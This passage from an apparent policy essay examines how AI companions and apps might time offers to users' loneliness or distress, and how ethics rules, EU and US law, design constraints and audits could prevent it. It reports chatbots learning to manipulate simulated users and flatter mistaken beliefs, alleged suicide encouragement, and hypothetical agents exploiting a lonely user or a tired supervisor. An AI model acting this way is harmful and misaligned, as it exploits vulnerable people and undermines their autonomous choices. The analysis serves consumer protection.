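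### Facebook and teenagers

The best-known accusation of targeting by mood predates these chatbots. It concerns the leaked 23-page Facebook document from the first section, which *The Australian* reported on in 2017. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document said that algorithms could infer the moods of young people, some as young as 14, from what they posted and whom they interacted with. It also described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

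Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reports that Facebook acknowledged that the document existed but disputed its purpose. Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* states that the company had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that a researcher had used anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook also admitted that the research had skipped its usual review.

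Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook told advertisers when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or depressed. She said that if a girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated it as a good moment to show her a beauty product (Tech Policy Press, *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*). Meta, as the company is now called, described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*).

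Internal messages cast doubt on that statement. Senator Grassley (2025) quoted some of them in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. While employees were discussing how to respond to *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether they really couldn't confirm that the company did not target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Grassley says the public denial appears to have been misleading.

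The exchange is good evidence that senior staff were not sure they could deny the practice, but weaker evidence that the practice happened. Sherman may have known of cases, or he may have meant that nobody had checked what advertisers could do.

Wynn-Williams (2025) gave more detail in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, and called emotional targeting "widespread" during her years at the company. Her supporting documents are less direct than her testimony. One is a 2016 marketing guide on how brands can "tap into emotions", general advice that any advertising agency might have written. Another is a patent for inferring personality characteristics, including emotional stability, from people's activity. Emotional stability is a trait, so the patent doesn't show that Facebook could tell when a particular teenager was having a bad day.

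Facebook's denial also doesn't rule out other kinds of timing. Aggregated data can show when unhappiness is common among teenagers, even if it can't identify which ones are unhappy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of teenagers feel insecure on Sunday evenings and 10% at other times. An advertiser who ran advertisements only on Sunday evenings would reach three times as many insecure teenagers per advertisement as at other times, without knowing anything about any individual. Software that learned to show advertisements when people were most likely to click could arrive at the same schedule, and the company could truthfully say that it had no tool for targeting emotions.

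The evidence therefore shows that the document exists and that people inside Facebook doubted the company's denial. A senior insider alleges that Facebook passed teenagers' moods to advertisers, which the company rejects. It is unknown whether any such targeting worked. Wynn-Williams testified that advertisers believe people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy, but she gave no sales figures, and the laboratory evidence on mood and spending is mixed.

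### Gambling offers after a loss

A gambling site can track how its customers are doing more easily than Facebook, which has to guess. The site records every loss as it happens and could send a bonus offer a minute later.

Even with a betting site's full records, showing that the site timed offers to losses would take some care. People who bet a lot also lose a lot, so a site that rewarded heavy betting would send many of its bonuses soon after losses even if it ignored the losses themselves. An investigator would need to compare customers who had bet similar amounts, some of whom had just lost and some of whom had just won. If those who had lost got more offers, the site was probably responding to the loss or to something closely linked to it. Whether those offers then led to more betting is a separate question, best tested by delaying offers at random.

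### Lawsuits and failures to protect

The most serious accusations against chatbots concern deaths. De Freitas and colleagues cite disputes involving two companies in their audit. A mother holds a Character.ai chatbot responsible for her son's suicide, and press reports say a Chai chatbot encouraged a man to end his life. These claims about what caused each death are allegations, not findings.

A chatbot fails to protect a user if it misses signs of distress or responds to them badly, whereas it targets the user if it uses the distress to decide when or how to pursue some other aim, such as a longer session or a sale. In earlier research, De Freitas and other colleagues found that companion apps often gave inadequate or harmful answers to users in a mental health crisis. That is evidence of failure to protect rather than targeting, because an app that ignored users' moods completely could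 do just as badly.

Memory makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot is exploiting a user's state or simply using what it has stored. A memory system that is faithful to what users say will store a false belief as readily as a true one, and a model that scores well for using relevant context will tend to mention it again. If a man tells such a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, it might spend the next month bringing them up and asking what they have done now. His family might well conclude that the system was exploiting his delusion to keep him talking, and the harm to him could be the same whether or not they were right.

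The chatbot's records could help a court decide between these explanations. If the chatbot brought up the neighbours equally often whether he was calm or frightened, the likelier fault is that its memory stores information without any check. If it brought them up mainly when he was frightened or about to log off, and he then stayed longer, the case for targeting would be much stronger.

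## Safeguards in health trials and legal limits on commercial products

University researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval before they send messages to lonely people at night. A company that messages the same people at the same hour to sell them something doesn't need this approval, although it must obey consumer, data-protection and AI laws. The committee reviews the plan before anyone gets a message and can reject it because it would do participants too little good, whereas a regulator usually has to show that a product breaks a specific rule.

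### What an ethics committee approves

Researchers have to tell an ethics committee who will take part, what the app will send, what could go wrong and how people can leave. Participants then agree to take part before the first prompt. In *Smoking cessation supported by a smartphone app*, Hope, Naughton and Notley (2025) describe this process for Quit Sense, which offers help in places where people used to smoke. A National Health Service (NHS) committee in Wales approved the study, volunteers could download a full information sheet, and they agreed at enrolment that the team could invite them to an interview.

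Consent is easier to obtain honestly when the app is designed to serve the participant's own goal. In MARS, the quit-smoking trial, the long-term goal is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12. A participant can judge whether the app is helping her reach that goal without understanding the decision rule. A companion app's user can't judge the app by its revenue target, because she doesn't know the target and it isn't a goal she would have.

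Advance consent is weaker when an app responds to people's states, because they are probably calm when they sign the form but may be stressed or craving a cigarette when they get a prompt. Trials deal with this mainly by letting people switch prompts off or leave at any time. People can leave companion apps too, but most of the audited apps sometimes pressed users to stay.

### Limits on prompts and on algorithms

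The MARS app limits when and how often it can prompt participants. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* explains that the app has six decision points a day, about two hours apart, so it can send at most six prompts for coping strategies each day. If a participant is driving or has switched on privacy mode, the app sends neither the prompt nor the survey that would follow it.

The driving rule depends on the phone's sensors, but privacy mode works even if the sensors are wrong. The participant can use it without giving a reason or waiting for the app to detect that she is busy.

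MARS also has a rule for when a participant's state is unknown. If a participant doesn't answer the app's questions about mood and access to cigarettes, and is randomly assigned an easy prompt, the app uses a message written for people who report neither a negative emotion nor available cigarettes. This default seems sensible, since someone who ignores a question may just be busy. An agent that learned from sales might respond to silence differently if people who stopped answering turned out to be good customers.

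Researchers normally have to report serious adverse events to the committee, which can pause or stop the trial. With timed prompts, it can be hard to tell whether the app caused the harm. A smoker who relapses an hour after a prompt may have been about to relapse anyway, especially if the app chose that moment because she was at risk. A micro-randomised trial makes this easier to judge because it includes similar moments without a prompt.

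Algorithms that learn during a trial are harder to supervise because, by the second week, the decision rule has changed since the committee reviewed it. AI4U and Ally+ both repeatedly retrained their personal models during the trial. Since a committee can't approve each version, it can instead approve limits that apply to all of them, such as a fixed list of messages and a maximum number per day, along with a simpler rule to use if something goes wrong.

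Somebody then has to check that the system stays within those limits. The detection faults in the smoking trial by Vinci and colleagues mostly resulted in lost data, but a team that was slow to notice problems could also miss an algorithm that had started messaging its most anxious participants too often. Limits on content work less well for an agent that writes its own messages, because nobody can read them all in advance.

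### A trial that hid its aim

Ally+, the walking chatbot, is a hard case because its researchers misled participants about the purpose of the study. Mishra and colleagues told them that the study was about how different contexts affect physical activity during the day, when its real aim was to learn whether a model could pick moments when people would answer the chatbot. Ethics boards at the researchers' institutions approved the deception. After three weeks, participants got an email that explained the real aim and why the team had concealed it.

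There is a good scientific reason not to tell participants that a study is counting their replies. If they know, they may reply more often, which would hide any effect of timing. For the same reason, the team paid the equivalent of $25 to anyone who kept the app installed for at least 14 days, even if they ignored every message from the chatbot.

The risk was also low. The app started at most three conversations a day, participants chose from ready-made answers, and the messages encouraged walking, which participants knew was the app's purpose. Getting a message at 2:10 instead of 2:00 was unlikely to harm anyone.

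But the team didn't tell participants that the app was choosing its moments by predicting when they would respond, and this prediction is what makes state-dependent targeting troubling. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this hidden influence on what people did could count as manipulation. It was probably not exploitation, because few people who wanted to walk more would object on reflection, though this is a guess. An email after the study explains the targeting too late for people to refuse to take part.

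A less deceptive design might have worked nearly as well. The researchers could have told everyone that the study would hide some details about how the app chose its messages and reveal them at the end. People who objected could then have declined to take part, and the rest would still not have known that replies were the measured outcome.

A company could use the same model to get users to reply more often to a companion app. Unlike the Ally+ team, it might have no outside approval, no end date and no plan to tell users what it had done.

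### What participants say about being watched

Hope and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the Quit Sense trial, 15 of whom had been offered the app. They were not worried about giving their phone numbers and addresses because they knew a university and the NHS were involved. One woman enrolled "straight away" for this reason. Her trust was reasonable, but it was based on the institutions rather than on what the software did with her data. People might place the same trust in a commercial app that looked clinical but lacked the same oversight.

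Some participants had joined partly because they wanted to feel accountable to someone, and calls from the research team helped motivate them. One woman who had to report every cigarette said she became embarrassed, "like I had someone watching over me", and began to smoke one cigarette where she would have smoked two. Others cut down because filling in the report was more trouble than the cigarette was worth. A safeguard that removed all discomfort from the app might therefore remove some of its benefit.

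Other people left out of embarrassment. One woman felt bad when she started smoking again and stopped using the app, just when it might have been useful. Another participant got rid of it on his quit date because it reminded him of smoking. An app that gives users the right to withdraw will lose some people it could have helped. The alternative is software that tries to keep people who have decided to stop using it, as some companion apps already do.

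These interviews probably give too favourable a picture. Of the 34 people invited, 13 didn't respond. Nine of the 15 interviewees from the app group were not smoking at the time, compared with a third of the trial participants who answered the six-week survey. In the trial of prompts for people with depressive symptoms, participants likewise preferred prompts that came after they had said they wanted to talk to someone. People seem to accept sensing and prompts when they have asked for help, but we know much less about people who left.

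There is even less evidence on young people. Guan and colleagues planned to compare how the programmes in their review handled ethics and involved young people in their design, but the studies reported too little about either. Twelve young people contributed to the review itself, seven as co-authors and five by discussing in an online session whether such programmes were acceptable and fitted their lives.

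### What published trials leave out

An ethics committee may see a full protocol, but outsiders have to rely on what researchers publish. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* covers 62 programmes, 44% of which did not specify the techniques they used to process data in real time. Without these details, outsiders cannot work out why the software classified one moment as stressful and another as calm.

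Yet 89% of the programme designs got full marks on a standard reporting checklist. The checklist was designed for health interventions in general and covers details such as materials, provider, schedule and tailoring. A team can therefore describe every message and still leave out how the software used heartbeat data to make decisions. The reviewers propose a new checklist for adaptive programmes. They also cite Oikonomidi and colleagues, who found that reports often lacked information critical to repeating an intervention.

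These gaps weaken the case for using health research as a model for companies. Trials have better rules about consent than about publishing algorithms, and many health researchers have not published the full decision rule that a regulator might ask a companion app to disclose.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and two of the bans concern manipulation and exploitation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the two bans.

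The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four elements, and a case must satisfy all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
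- This causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

State-dependent targeting can satisfy the second element. The Commission notes that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". One of its examples of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. This system is very similar to the hypothetical companion app.

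The ban can also apply when nobody ordered the targeting. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate people because doing so gets better human feedback, as happened in the experiments with simulated users. Merely incidental behaviour is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. A company that never checked how its agent times offers would find it harder to rely on this exception.

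The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so an app isn't exempt just because it discloses what it is doing. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for an agent with memory, because its offer might work on one user because of what she told it last week but not on most other people.

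Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A $12 upgrade that the user can cancel the next morning would rarely count as significant harm.

Many small losses may not count as significant when added together, either. In the earlier example, better timing raises the share of users who accept an offer from 5% to 6.7%. If an app makes one $12 offer to each of a million users, that increase brings in 17,000 more sales, worth $204,000, but no buyer loses more than $12. The Commission counts scale as a factor, but also writes that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case.

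In the Commission's examples, a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use could cause significant harm, but one that is merely more engaging because it seems human probably does not. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking also falls outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits.

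By that reasoning, the ban would probably also allow the photograph of the smoker's daughter in the earlier example, because the fourth element concerns harm, not her endorsement.

### Why loneliness is not on the list

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. But authorities don't have to show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because these groups are legally presumed to be less able to protect themselves.

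The list doesn't include feeling sad or lonely for an evening. The European Commission states that loneliness and grievances are not covered because anyone can experience them and they are not specific to a social or economic group. The Commission adds that exploiting them may still fall under the first ban.

The second ban does not cover loneliness on its own because it protects people as members of groups. Loneliness is not excluded for being temporary, since the Commission accepts temporary unemployment and excessive debt as possible vulnerabilities, and debt can pass too. A lonely woman of 35 is not protected by the ban, but she might have been at 15, might be at 80, or might be now if she had a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability. Even then, the system would have to exploit a vulnerability due to her age or disability, and her belonging to the group would not be enough.

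A short list of groups is reasonable because nearly everyone is sometimes lonely, tired or sad, and a ban that covered every such moment might restrict ordinary advertising. But the list will miss much of the problem, because one person's stress can vary greatly from day to day, as the sensor data showed. An agent with memory might be able to distinguish that person's bad days from ordinary ones.

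Lawyers could argue for a broad or a narrow reading of both bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says their underlying goal is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which favours including momentary states. But the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Its guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and only the courts can settle the question.

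The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but didn't settle it either. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. They concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The bans on manipulation and exploitation remain in force, and the list of vulnerabilities still doesn't include emotional states.

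### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a companion app used at home, or a call centre that uses voice recognition to track whether its customers are angry, though the call centre can't track its staff this way.

The European Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm, which excludes inferences from what the person writes. The Act also treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. In the earlier example, a coding agent waits until its supervisor is tired on a Friday evening. If the agent inferred his fatigue from his messages, either exclusion would be enough to put it outside the ban, even though he is at work.

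Emotion recognition outside work and education is lawful but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act's transparency rules, including a duty to tell people when a system recognises their emotions, already apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the deadline as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

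Because the definition depends on biometric data, the law could regulate the quit-smoking app from the first section more strictly than the companion app. The quit-smoking app infers a woman's stress from a chest strap. If stress counts as an emotion, which isn't certain, the app is a high-risk system. The companion app infers from the same woman's messages that she is upset, but those messages aren't biometric data, so it isn't an emotion recognition system.

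### Consumer and data-protection law

EU consumer law is probably a better tool against small, well-timed sales. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission points out that a practice can break consumer law without causing significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

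Authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This test comes closer to covering state-dependent targeting than anything in the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities. A bereavement would probably be serious enough, but an ordinary lonely evening might not be. The requirement that the trader acted knowingly is also a problem, because if an agent discovered by itself that lonely users buy more, its operator could claim not to have known.

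Data-protection law requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, to state its purpose clearly, and to use no more data than that purpose requires. Using information about health, such as a diagnosis of depression, usually requires explicit consent or another specific exception. A note that someone was lonely on Tuesday may not count as health data, but it is still personal data. A user who told her companion about a bad day so that it could comfort her has not obviously agreed to let the company use that information for sales. She can also object to direct marketing based on a profile of her, and the company must then stop.

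People can use the right to object only if they know they are being profiled. They can request a copy of their data, but a list of stored facts doesn't show when the agent uses them. A company might also obtain valid consent with a vague line about personalised offers that users don't read. The Commission regards systems that comply with data-protection law as more likely to be engaging in lawful persuasion, so such a line could help a seller defend its targeting as lawful.

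The EU may soon replace the directive. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the directive's rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty duties for digital products. The European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the proposal came out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

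The proposal targets manipulative interfaces and addictive design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of it but leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that some of the proposal's restrictions would apply only to minors. If the old rule on aggressive practices survives, it could help an adult who gets an honest offer on a bad evening more than the new duties would.

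### Companion laws in California and New York

Two US states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by its memory, as a system that keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise conversations and encourage further use. Companies must have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

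California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has similar rules. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Neither law limits how a company may use a person's mood to sell her something. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The reminders also do little about the timing of sales pitches. Someone who writes to a companion for twenty minutes before bed will never reach the three-hour mark, and knowing that the companion is software doesn't tell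 her why it mentioned an upgrade at that moment.

### A paid offer to a lonely user at night

Suppose a 34-year-old woman writes to her companion app at 11:40 p.m. that she has nobody to talk to. The app's memory shows that she bought extras on two similar evenings. The app replies kindly, then offers her voice calls for $12 a month. It describes the calls accurately, she can cancel at any time, and she is not in danger.

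An ethics committee would almost certainly reject the offer as a treatment for loneliness, because its goal is revenue and nobody has shown that the calls help. The committee might approve it as an experiment if participants had agreed to take part, could get their money back, and were protected by an emergency plan. But the committee has no say if the company simply makes the offer, even if the company randomises the timing and calls this product testing.

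The offer could count as manipulation under the AI Act, but $12 is unlikely to be the significant harm that the Act's ban requires. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover her loneliness, and its rules on emotion recognition don't cover her text. Consumer law offers the best chance of stopping the sale, if an authority can show that the app used her loneliness and that this was likely to change her decision. Data-protection law could also forbid the offer if she never agreed to let the company use her conversations for marketing. In California and New York, the companion laws permit the offer as long as the company has made the required disclosures and has a procedure for suicidal users.

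Small changes to the case make a large difference to some rules and none to others:

| What changes | Rules for health trials | EU law | California and New York companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app infers her mood from her voice | Her consent must cover the recordings | The company must tell her about the emotion recognition | No difference |
| She is 15 | A parent usually has to consent as well | Her age is a listed vulnerability, but significant harm is still necessary | California requires reminders to take a break |
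| She mentions suicide | The safety plan applies and the team would normally stop the offers | The AI Act's bans apply if the app manipulates her in a way likely to cause serious harm | The app must refer her to a crisis service, but no rule expressly forbids a later offer |
| The offers continue every night until she is in debt | The team would have to report the harm and probably stop | The ban on manipulation becomes much easier to apply | No difference |
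| The app offers a free relaxation exercise instead | A committee could approve it if she consents to the prompts | The AI Act's bans very probably don't apply | No difference |

A health researcher would need the user's consent to time the free exercise to her loneliness, but the AI Act's bans would not stop a company from doing so secretly, because it is unlikely to harm her. The legality of the paid offer depends mainly on how much she loses and how the app learned her mood, and much less on whether she would still want the voice calls in the morning.

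## Constraints and audits that could stop exploitation

The law might well let the companion app make its $12 offer at 11:40 p.m., so the lonely user's protection depends largely on how the company builds the app. The company could restrict what the agent is rewarded for in training, what it remembers, what information can influence an offer and when it can make one, or a regulator could require these limits. An agent may find a way around any of these limits, so somebody also has to check how it behaves in practice.

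### Taking sales out of the reward

Training that rewards sales teaches an agent to find users' weak moments because offers sent then bring more reward. The most direct constraint is to stop rewarding sales, time spent in the app and raw user ratings. In the earlier formula, τ is the extra reward from sending a prompt. If a sale brings no reward, τ for an upgrade offer is zero on both good and bad evenings, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

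The experiments with simulated users are the best evidence that rewarding a chatbot for high user ratings can lead to targeting. A different training algorithm probably wouldn't have prevented it, since Williams and colleagues found similar results with a second algorithm in preliminary tests. They blame the feedback itself. Users may like being told they are right, give a thumbs-up before the harm appears, or be unable to see what the chatbot did.

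Paid raters have some of the same weaknesses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which learn to predict what human raters like and often supply the reward in chatbot training. These models often gave higher scores to well-written answers that flattered a user's mistaken beliefs than to more accurate answers.

A company can also reintroduce sales as a goal without noticing. Suppose it trains ten versions of its companion with no reward for sales, tries each on 50,000 users and keeps the one that earns the most. If one version happens to mention upgrades mainly to lonely users, and lonely users buy more, the company may well keep that version. The constraint therefore has to cover how the company chooses between versions as well as how it trains them.

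Rewarding an agent only for sales that the buyer still wants the next morning would be safer, since this comes close to the reflection test for exploitation. But many buyers wouldn't answer when asked, and an agent could also earn the reward by talking people into being satisfied. Carroll and colleagues identified this second problem in their comparison of objectives.

### Keeping distress out of sales decisions

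Another constraint would let the agent use signs of distress to offer support but not to sell anything. Engineers could enforce this by splitting the agent in two. One part would process the conversation and could respond with comfort, an exercise or a crisis line. The other would decide about offers, and would receive only the user's current plan and anything the user had asked to buy. This is harder if a single language model writes every reply, because the messages that show distress are still in its input when it makes an offer.

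Even a strict split can fail because other information can predict mood. In the earlier example, the user is lonely at 10% of moments. Suppose that 40% of her lonely moments fall after 11 p.m., compared with 10% of the others. About 31% of her late moments are then lonely, compared with 28% of the moments flagged by the imperfect mood detector in that example. With the same effects as before, an offer after 11 p.m. gains an average of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for an offer at a flagged moment. An agent with a clock but no access to her mood would therefore do slightly better than one with the detector.

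Hiding the time of day from the agent would not prevent state-dependent targeting, because the agent could also infer a person's state from short messages, a long gap since the last conversation or a record of late purchases. The agent also needs to know the time for good reasons, such as not waking people up.

A better rule would restrict the agent's behaviour instead of its inputs. For example, it could require that the agent make offers no more often when people are distressed than when they are calm, whatever information it uses. Checking this requires measuring distress, so the company would need to assign the measurement to a team with no part in sales and keep the data away from the sales software.

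The company could go further and block offers whenever the detector flags distress. If offers would otherwise arrive at random, the detector would block 25% of them, and the share that reached the user at lonely moments would fall from 10% to 4%. Most of the seller's lost offers would be due to false alarms, but those false alarms wouldn't hurt anyone.

Companies would also argue about what counts as support. The app could describe its $12 voice calls as comfort for a lonely user, and they might be comforting. The simplest test is whether the company earns anything if the user accepts. By that test, a free relaxation exercise is support, but a free trial that turns into a subscription is an offer.

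Banning all use of inferred distress would block help when people most need it, though a ban would be simpler. A comment on the forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of chatbot users said, without being asked, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. This is weak evidence, because the researchers collected the data in late 2021, before today's chatbots, and people can't know what they would have done otherwise. But even if only a few of these users were right, turning off distress detection would be a serious mistake. The AI companion laws in New York and California also require companies to respond to suicidal users.

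### Taking away the choice of moment

An agent that doesn't choose when to make offers can't time them to a user's weak moments. Users could set the hours for offers, as participants in HeartSteps did for walking suggestions, or separate software could draw the times at random. Random timing would prevent the agent from sending extra offers on bad evenings, but some would still arrive then. A user who is lonely 10% of the time would get about 10% of her offers while lonely.

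Fixed times work less well for programmes that are trying to help. *SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 68 adults who used Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, for ten weeks. Participants told the app when they usually brushed, and it scheduled its decision points a fixed interval before those times. This suited people with regular habits, but for nearly a quarter of participants, at least 30% of brushings came before the decision point, too early for the app to encourage them.

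Gazi and colleagues propose scheduling earlier for people with irregular habits. Their rule is

*t* = *t̂* + *cσ*,

where *t̂* is the predicted brushing time, *σ* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *c* is a negative number that the designer chooses. With *c* at −1.5, someone expected to brush at 10 p.m., give or take 20 minutes, would have a decision point at 9:30. For someone whose brushing time varied by two hours, it would be at 7 p.m.

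In one comparison, Gazi and colleagues wanted a decision point to precede at least eight in ten of a person's brushings. When decision points came an average of about four and a half hours before brushing, fixed intervals met this goal for about 85% of participants and the new scheduling rule for about 95%. The new rule had no advantage when the goal was only two in three. The study used past data, so it couldn't test whether better scheduling made anyone brush more. The method also has to learn how regular each person's habits are, and that information would be useful to a seller. It therefore makes sense to restrict the timing of offers but let support adapt.

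Waiting periods are another option, and the model of sadness and impatience from the earlier experiments suggests why they might work. In that example, a sad user with a β of 0.7 accepted an upgrade worth $10 to her tonight because the $12 charge next month felt like $8.40. If the upgrade starts tomorrow, the pleasure is also delayed and feels like only $7, so she refuses. A trial would have to test whether real users behave as the model predicts.

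It also matters when the wait ends. A 24-hour wait that starts at 11:40 p.m. ends at 11:40 p.m. the next day, when she may be just as lonely. A wait that ended at noon would be shorter and probably more effective. But any wait is a nuisance for people who know what they want, and an agent could still use it to encourage her to go through with the purchase.

### Making memory visible and temporary

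If the companion app's notes about moods and purchases expired after a week, it would lose its record that the user bought extras on two similar evenings. It would still have what it had learned from other users, which may be more useful. In the live sales test on Alibaba's platform 1688, an agent kept almost two-thirds of its advantage over a plain agent when it had no notes on individual merchants.

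Letting users see and delete memories doesn't tell them when the agent uses one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, discovered that ChatGPT was using his past chats when it added an unwanted sign to a picture of his dog. He complained that users were losing control of the context, the information a model takes into account. Willison could see the sign, but a user whose upgrade offer arrives on Tuesday instead of Thursday has no similar clue that the agent used a memory to time it.

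Deleting a conversation also has to delete whatever the system has derived from it. If a background process has already added a line about a user's bad evening to a summary, deleting the original chat may not remove that line.

Expiry limits on stored information would do the most harm to programmes that depend on a long record. Quit Sense learns where a person smokes before the quit date and uses those locations for weeks afterwards, so it would not work with a one-week limit. Different limits for different kinds of information would be more sensible. A record of an allergy should stay until the user deletes it, but a note that she felt lonely on Tuesday could expire within days unless she asked the agent to keep it.

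Auditors would need some records that users might want to delete. A company could keep a sealed copy that the agent can't read and destroy it after the audit. If a user wanted the sealed copy deleted too, the company should probably delete it, even though the audit might then leave out the people with the most to hide from a companion app.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes parts of these constraints. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for manipulation or undermining human autonomy. It also barred the models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of large language models. In one example, a user on the free plan is considering an upgrade but is short of money. The approved answer compares the plans and says the free one may be enough.

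OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar overall and the promise about manipulation unchanged.

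Some of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes is close to the reflection test. The model should consider both what the user wants now and how she might respond if she had more information or time to think. In OpenAI's example, someone might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as her decision. A companion that followed this guidance might remind a lonely user that she could wait until tomorrow to decide about the voice calls, but it would not refuse to sell them to her.

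The new edition also has a section on memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes. Under that section, a model should not use information merely because it is available or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If a user asks how the model used her information, it should answer fully and correctly.

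These rules might not protect the companion app's user. The 2025 ban on upselling concerned the revenue of companies that provide language models, and the same edition gives the example of a business using a model to sell cars. So a companion company could probably build its app on an OpenAI model and instruct it to sell upgrades. KIberblick also reports that preferences inferred from context can never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and the instructions of the company that builds an app rank above those of its users. If a model only inferred from context that a user would regret the upgrade, it would probably still have to offer it, as long as it didn't manipulate her.

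The Model Spec also applies only to the model. Suppose the companion company writes separate software to time its notifications and uses the model only to write them. The model could follow every rule and write an honest, friendly message, and the other software could still send it at a bad time for the user.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Good character might help in cases that no rule covers, but an auditor can more easily check whether an agent obeyed a ban on upselling than whether it has good character.

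Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company didn't know its model was breaking its rules on flattery because it hadn't run the right tests.

### Simulated users who differ only in state

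An outside auditor can test a companion app with pairs of simulated users. Both users in a pair could follow the same script for three weeks, chatting with the companion and buying extras on two bad evenings. Then, at 11:40 one night, one writes that she has nobody to talk to, and the other writes that she has just had a nice dinner with friends. The auditor records whether each gets an offer, at what price and how soon. The auditor can estimate how much the stated mood changes the offers by repeating this with many pairs and choosing at random which account sends which message. Some pairs should send identical messages to show how much the offers vary by chance.

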